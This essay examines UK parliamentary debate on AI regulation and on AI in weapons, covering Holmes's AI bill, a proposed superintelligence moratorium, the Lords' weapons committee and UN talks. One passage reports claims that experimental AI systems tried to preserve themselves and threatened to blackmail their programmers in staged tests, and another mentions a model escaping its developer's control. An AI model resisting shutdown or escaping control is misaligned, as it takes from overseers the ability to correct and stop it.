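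Holmes's examples help to show why. People whom an AI system rejects for a job or a loan often do not know that AI was involved, and Holmes asked where they were supposed to complain. They are harmed by the voluntary system's failures while ministers watch how it performs.

In Church in Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), Inge praised the government for including fairness, accountability and redress among its principles, but called a voluntary code "surely inadequate" for companies that had repeatedly put profit before safety. He wanted a statutory authority with industry funding, as under the Online Safety Act. He could not see why taxpayers should pay to test products for some of the richest companies in history. Inge put more weight on this point than the bill's sponsor, Holmes, who had not mentioned an industry levy when he went through the clauses.

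Inge also wanted financial penalties for corporations that "intentionally flout best practice" and clearly harm consumers. This test is narrow, because intent is difficult to prove and a company that was only careless would not be penalised.

Camrose rejected almost all of this for the time being. He said that regulators could already act, and that the government was spending more than £100 million on supporting them and on AI research, including £10 million to build their expertise. A team in his department would do the co-ordinating that Holmes wanted to give to an authority. He said that compulsory AI officers could be a disproportionate burden for most uses, and that nobody had yet shown that labelling would work on a large scale. His main concern was that a law passed too soon might be ineffective or quickly out of date.

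He had some support outside the government. Baroness Stowell, whose committee had just reported on large language models, opposed an AI authority and feared that extensive rules would protect the biggest companies from competition. Others thought the government was talking but not acting. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands".

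Ministers had already conceded the principle of legislation. Lord Young read out their statement, published the month before, that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country" once people understood the risks better. Only the timing remained in dispute, and Holmes asked what the government expected to know in a year that it did not know already. Camrose's caution made sense for labels, which depended on unproven technology. It was less convincing on the authority's job of looking for gaps, because his department planned to do much of the same work. Ministers had quietly shut down the CDEI's board six months earlier, and would have found it harder to do the same to a body set up by law.

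The House gave the bill a second reading, which is approval in principle. It never became law, because Parliament broke up at the end of May for the general election and unfinished bills lapsed. Kidron had suggested putting the contents of Holmes's bill into the data protection bill then before Parliament. Camrose did not answer her, and the data bill lapsed too because of the election.

### A new government and still no AI law

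In the March debate Baroness Twycross had promised that "a Labour Government would act decisively and not delay". Labour won the election in July 2024, and Croft returned to AI that month in the new Parliament's first King's Speech debate. The new ministers planned a bill to make companies keep their voluntary promise to submit their most advanced models for safety tests before release. But by March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, was warning that ministers might be delaying the bill to please the Trump administration (Jackson, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, 2025). The following February, Lord Chris Holmes complained in *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (2026) that there was still neither a draft bill nor a consultation.

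With no law expected soon, the Bishop of Hereford, Richard Jackson, asked for a much stronger measure. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities. Three days earlier the minister, Baroness Lloyd, had told Hunt that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was achievable (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

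Jackson welcomed AI for diagnosing disease and discovering drugs, but he feared a system that sets its own goals. He argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, taking love in Thomas Aquinas's sense of willing the good of another. He also said that experimental systems had already tried to preserve themselves, even threatening to blackmail their programmers. Until developers could build wisdom and love into machines, and shut the machines down safely, he said, "an international moratorium is the only safe way forward" (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford speaks in debate on establishing moratorium on super-intelligent AI* (2026)).

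Jackson's argument about shutdown is the stronger one. Engineers can test whether a system resists being switched off, and a failed test is a clear reason to stop. He overstated his evidence by calling the systems "super AI", since the well-known blackmail cases came from staged tests of ordinary models, but the behaviour was still a bad sign. His condition about love is much harder to apply. He pointed out that love led members of the House to opposite conclusions on assisted dying. If loving people can disagree about that, nobody could say when a machine had enough love for the moratorium to end.

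On 4 June Jackson returned to the subject in a debate that Holmes had secured on a general AI bill. He said it was "insufficient" to regulate sector by sector, because the risks that experts warn about "are systemic, and potentially catastrophic". He wanted guardrails "at the point of development" (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Hereford takes part in debate on regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The white paper is weak on this point because, although a medical regulator can judge a chatbot's medical advice, no sector regulator is responsible for a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use. Jackson's position also differed sharply from that of Croft and his committee colleagues, who advised against general AI regulation in 2018.

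### Croft's last speech

The day after Jackson's June speech, Croft said in Mullally's debate that AI needed "the brake as well as the accelerator". He tried to identify that brake in his last speech in the Lords, on 23 July 2026, in a debate that Kidron led on technology and national sovereignty.

He argued that AI was moving too quickly for the public to learn to trust it, for new jobs to replace old ones or for governments to build up expertise, and that this pace might destroy the benefits AI was meant to bring. He said the acceleration was not inevitable and pointed to investors who had put in huge sums and wanted large returns soon. In the Diocese of Oxford's *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*, he argued that "a responsible, balancing slowing down" could come only from individual nations asserting their sovereignty or from nations acting together. He said Britain had no clear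 standard for judging new developments and investments. He asked what ministers were doing to show that they were willing to slow development, and what they were doing to build an international coalition.

He was broadly right about the missing standard. The House of Lords Library (2026) told members before the debate that the UK had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty and had instead tried to build its own capabilities while working with other countries. His proposal for nations to act alone was weaker. If Britain slowed AI development at home, companies in the United States and China could carry on and British people would still be affected by the results, so most of the slowing would have to come from the coalition.

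The government has since taken steps towards the coalition. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. Business Quarter lists four areas it would cover, which do not include slowing development: human oversight, openness and incident reporting by developers, independent evaluation, and beneficial uses of AI.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October ministers tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Burnham accepts that the bill does not fully deal with AI, but he wants an international agreement before a dedicated law, and he has set no date for one. Parliament's human rights committee called for comprehensive AI legislation in September. The government replied in November by stressing the role of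 existing regulators, as its Conservative predecessor had done in March 2023.

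## AI in weapons and human responsibility

Croft raised the subject of weapons in his speech of 25 May 2022, eighteen months before the Bletchley summit, which did not cover them. He was discussing the principle that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. He called lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, "a major piece of unfinished business" from both of the Lords' earlier AI reports. He wanted a United Nations treaty to "limit the deployment of killer robots of all kinds", and he hoped Britain would take a leading role in governing research on them, according to Church in Parliament.

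Croft did not say which weapons he counted as killer robots. "All kinds" might include Phalanx, a gun on most of the Royal Navy's major ships that can find an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Peers later asked witnesses from Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty, about Phalanx. The witnesses said their objections did not apply to it, as Lord Hamilton, a Conservative former defence minister, recalled in Hansard (2024).

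### The committee on AI in weapon systems

In January 2023 the Lords began a year-long inquiry into AI in weapons through a new select committee, which had been Lord Clement-Jones's idea. Lord Lisvane, who belongs to no party, chaired it. Christopher Cocksworth, then Bishop of Coventry, was a member from 31 January to 6 November, according to UK Parliament's *The Lord Bishop of Coventry*. He left less than four weeks before the committee published its report.

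In April 2023, Cocksworth asked about the people who build the weapons. The Ministry of Defence had suggested that private companies were a useful moral check on it, because they would refuse work they disapproved of. Cocksworth asked whether that was true, and whether technologists should take a "digital Hippocratic oath", an idea from earlier evidence. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe replied that staff at large technology companies had protested against Pentagon contracts, but that the companies still faced pressure from shareholders (UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)). A check that depends on staff protests is weak, because a ministry can look for another supplier whose staff don't object.

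The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. Ministers answered in February, in the UK Government's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). These were the main recommendations and replies:

| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Keep human control at every stage, above all when selecting and attacking targets | Accepted, but the type of control will vary with the weapon and the setting |
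| Never transfer accountability to machines | Accepted entirely |
| Define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Lead the way to a swift international agreement that prohibits weapons unable to comply with the laws of war | Existing law is enough, though talks should continue |
| Lead efforts to ban AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever use it makes of AI |
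| Publish the membership and minutes of the ministry's AI ethics panel | Accepted |

The committee was less demanding than Croft about the form of an agreement. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) explains that the committee would have accepted either a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarified existing law. But it was more precise about what to prohibit, using the test of whether a weapon could comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and others in war. It put "the retention of human moral agency" at the centre of that test.

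The committee wanted a complete ban on AI in nuclear weapons systems because it could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. An enemy might also hack the system or corrupt its training data, and officials might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact. The government's promise deals with only part of this danger, because a prime minister who makes the final decision personally could still base it on a false warning from an AI system.

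### What Cocksworth took from the evidence

Cocksworth, now Dean of Windsor, later wrote about the inquiry in the Anglican magazine The Living Church. He found the evidence "fascinating and frightening", especially when pioneers of AI warned of risks to humanity's existence. But he learned that much military use of AI was uncontroversial. He said the inquiry had reinforced the moral position he brought to it.

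That position starts from the belief that God made human beings in his own image. In The Living Church's *AI — Not Made in the Image & Likeness of God*, Cocksworth argues that what people call a machine's intelligence is computation, and that crediting machines with human qualities is "only one step away from idolatry". He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, by way of the writer Nicole Kunkel, between the "reckoning" machines can do and the "judgment" humans can exercise. A person can see a situation as a whole, show mercy, depart from instructions and answer for the decision afterwards. Cocksworth thinks that anyone who passes this responsibility to a machine denies part of their own humanity.

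The point about answering for a decision does not depend on the religious premise, which will persuade only some readers. A court can question an officer about an attack and punish him for it, but it cannot usefully do either to a computer. The claim about judgment is more open to dispute because it describes human judgment at its best, whereas Black had reminded the committee that soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and that a small number commit war crimes.

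### The Bishop of Newcastle's speech

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Helen-Ann Hartley, the Bishop of Newcastle, noted that Cocksworth was present and hoped he would not mind her speaking on his behalf. Her speech is in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Newcastle emphasises importance of caution and public endorsement*.

Hartley started with the just war tradition, a body of mainly Christian thought about when and how it is right to fight. Politicians must make sure that a war is just, and the armed forces must fight it justly. Hartley said both had to meet the tests of proportionality and discrimination, which she did not define. Proportionality means that the harm must not be excessive compared with the good the war or attack is meant to achieve. Discrimination means telling legitimate targets apart from people soldiers must not attack, such as civilians and surrendered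 troops.

Hartley accepted that the armed forces would use AI, saying it opened "new avenues of military practice that cannot be refused". She pointed out that the committee, in its title, told the government to proceed as well as to be cautious. She objected to handing decisions, and the moral burden of their results, to a system with "no moral capacity and too much opacity".

Opacity is the weaker of these two reasons. Black had told the committee that the human mind is a black box too, and that armies already accept some risk about how a soldier will behave. A machine's lack of moral capacity is the more serious reason. Hartley did not explain why a machine lacks it, but Cocksworth's essay does, arguing that a machine does not understand what it is doing to a person and that nobody can hold it to account.

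Hartley thought utilitarianism, which judges an action by adding up its good and bad results, was the easiest kind of morality to fit to digital systems. A program can compare the expected deaths from two attacks, but it is much harder to program a duty that holds even when breaking it would cause fewer deaths. She therefore wanted the armed forces to name and explain their own values and build them into the command and control of these weapons. She also wanted designers to consider human values, including virtue, while developing a weapon.

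Two of the committee's witnesses had described the same difficulty. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, said that the laws of war combine a right to life with the weighing of deaths, and that he knew no straightforward way to code that tension. Courtney Bowman of the software company Palantir said that machine-assisted decisions were shifting attention to measurable results and away from working through distinction and proportionality, as the just war tradition requires.

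Hartley described a database that had identified 37,000 potential targets from their "apparent links" to an enemy. She quoted an intelligence officer: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". She did not name the system, but the details match press reports about Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, told the House that officers reportedly spent 20 seconds considering each of Lavender's targets. An apparent link is poor evidence that someone is a fighter, and 20 seconds is very little time to check or to weigh the danger to people nearby.

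On this account, however, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person considered each target before an attack. A treaty of the sort Croft wanted might not cover such a system. Hartley's demand to "attach human responsibility to each action" does cover it, and her example shows that a human decision can become a formality.

She then conceded that autonomous weapons designed in keeping with military culture might, at best, strengthen the moral side of just war by "reducing or eliminating collateral damage". But she also warned of a "cultural rewiring or feedback loop" that would erode people's sense of responsibility.

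Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, had drawn a bolder conclusion from the same possibility. He told the committee that the ministry should test people and machines in the same scenarios. If the machines attacked fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, he said, it would be "unethical not to delegate authority" to them. Hartley did not say what she would do if a human check led to more civilian deaths. Dear's test also has a gap, because a simulator can measure only the errors its designers have thought of.

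Hartley ended by welcoming the government's statement on accountability and asking ministers to commit to public confidence and education. She saw an opportunity for Britain to lead internationally but did not ask for a treaty. The ministry had already said in a written reply that it did not usually consult the public at large. In the debate, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, offered "as much transparency and consultation as possible" within the limits of national security, but did not mention public education.

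### The case for autonomous weapons

Several speakers thought caution was the greater danger. Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, said Britain would be "mad not to proceed" with finding ways to exploit AI's advantages. He declared that he advised three companies with an interest in military AI. Lord Stevens wanted a bigger navy and said it would need AI to make the most of its ships. Hamilton argued that Britain would be at a serious disadvantage if its enemies adopted AI and it did not.

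Earl Attlee made the most persuasive argument, although he began with an example against weapons that choose their own targets. In it, an officer controlling a drone finds a group of enemy armoured vehicles close together in the open, without camouflage, while their crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. The officer has read that enemy units are losing cohesion and can see that these soldiers have given up. A drone choosing its own targets might detect the vehicles without recognising that their crews have given up.

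But Attlee then considered Ukraine, where both sides jam the signals between drones and their operators. A jammed drone is useless if it needs a person's permission to fire, but it can still attack if it can choose its own target. He said a country fighting for survival would have to use drones that can choose their own targets, or risk heavy casualties and defeat. He made an exception for a country bound by a relevant treaty, but thought such a treaty would be hard to negotiate.

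His argument explains why a voluntary promise of human control may not last through a desperate war. It also gives a reason to seek an agreement before such a war begins, provided that countries can check whether others are keeping it. Payne doubted that they could. He told the committee that developing military AI takes little more than computers and scientists, that much of the work looks civilian, and that the incentive to cheat would be huge.

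### What the government would not sign

Ministers and bishops used almost the same words about accountability. The government said that responsibility for using weapons could never pass to a machine and would remain within the chain of command. It promised "context-appropriate human involvement" from design to the investigation after an attack. For example, a high-speed system defending a ship might need more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city.

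This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it does not guarantee that anyone will have the time or knowledge to properly judge a particular attack. Payne called meaningful human control the "last trench-line" in a long retreat. Armies had first spoken of a person making each decision, and then of a person supervising the machine.

The government also refused to define autonomous weapons, because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. Minto told the House that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Just over an hour earlier, Hamilton had said that Phalanx could operate as "a completely automated weapons system" and was probably doing so in the Red Sea. The committee would have called a weapon fully autonomous if, once switched on, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further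 human input. Phalanx comes close to meeting that definition, although its targets are usually missiles. Nobody could test Minto's assurance to Parliament, because the government had no definition of its own.

Minto rejected a swift international agreement. He argued that countries that ignored the law could use one to restrict the weapons and research of law-abiding countries, which "would be a gift to our adversaries". Britain had, however, co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons in March 2023, and it preferred to continue diplomacy through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement that restricts particular types of weapon.

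The convention's members met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. By the middle of the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 21 November they agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The UN's head of disarmament called this a "significant achievement", while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

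Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations. That counts against Minto's argument, because Russia would have had good reason to accept a treaty that favoured Britain's adversaries.
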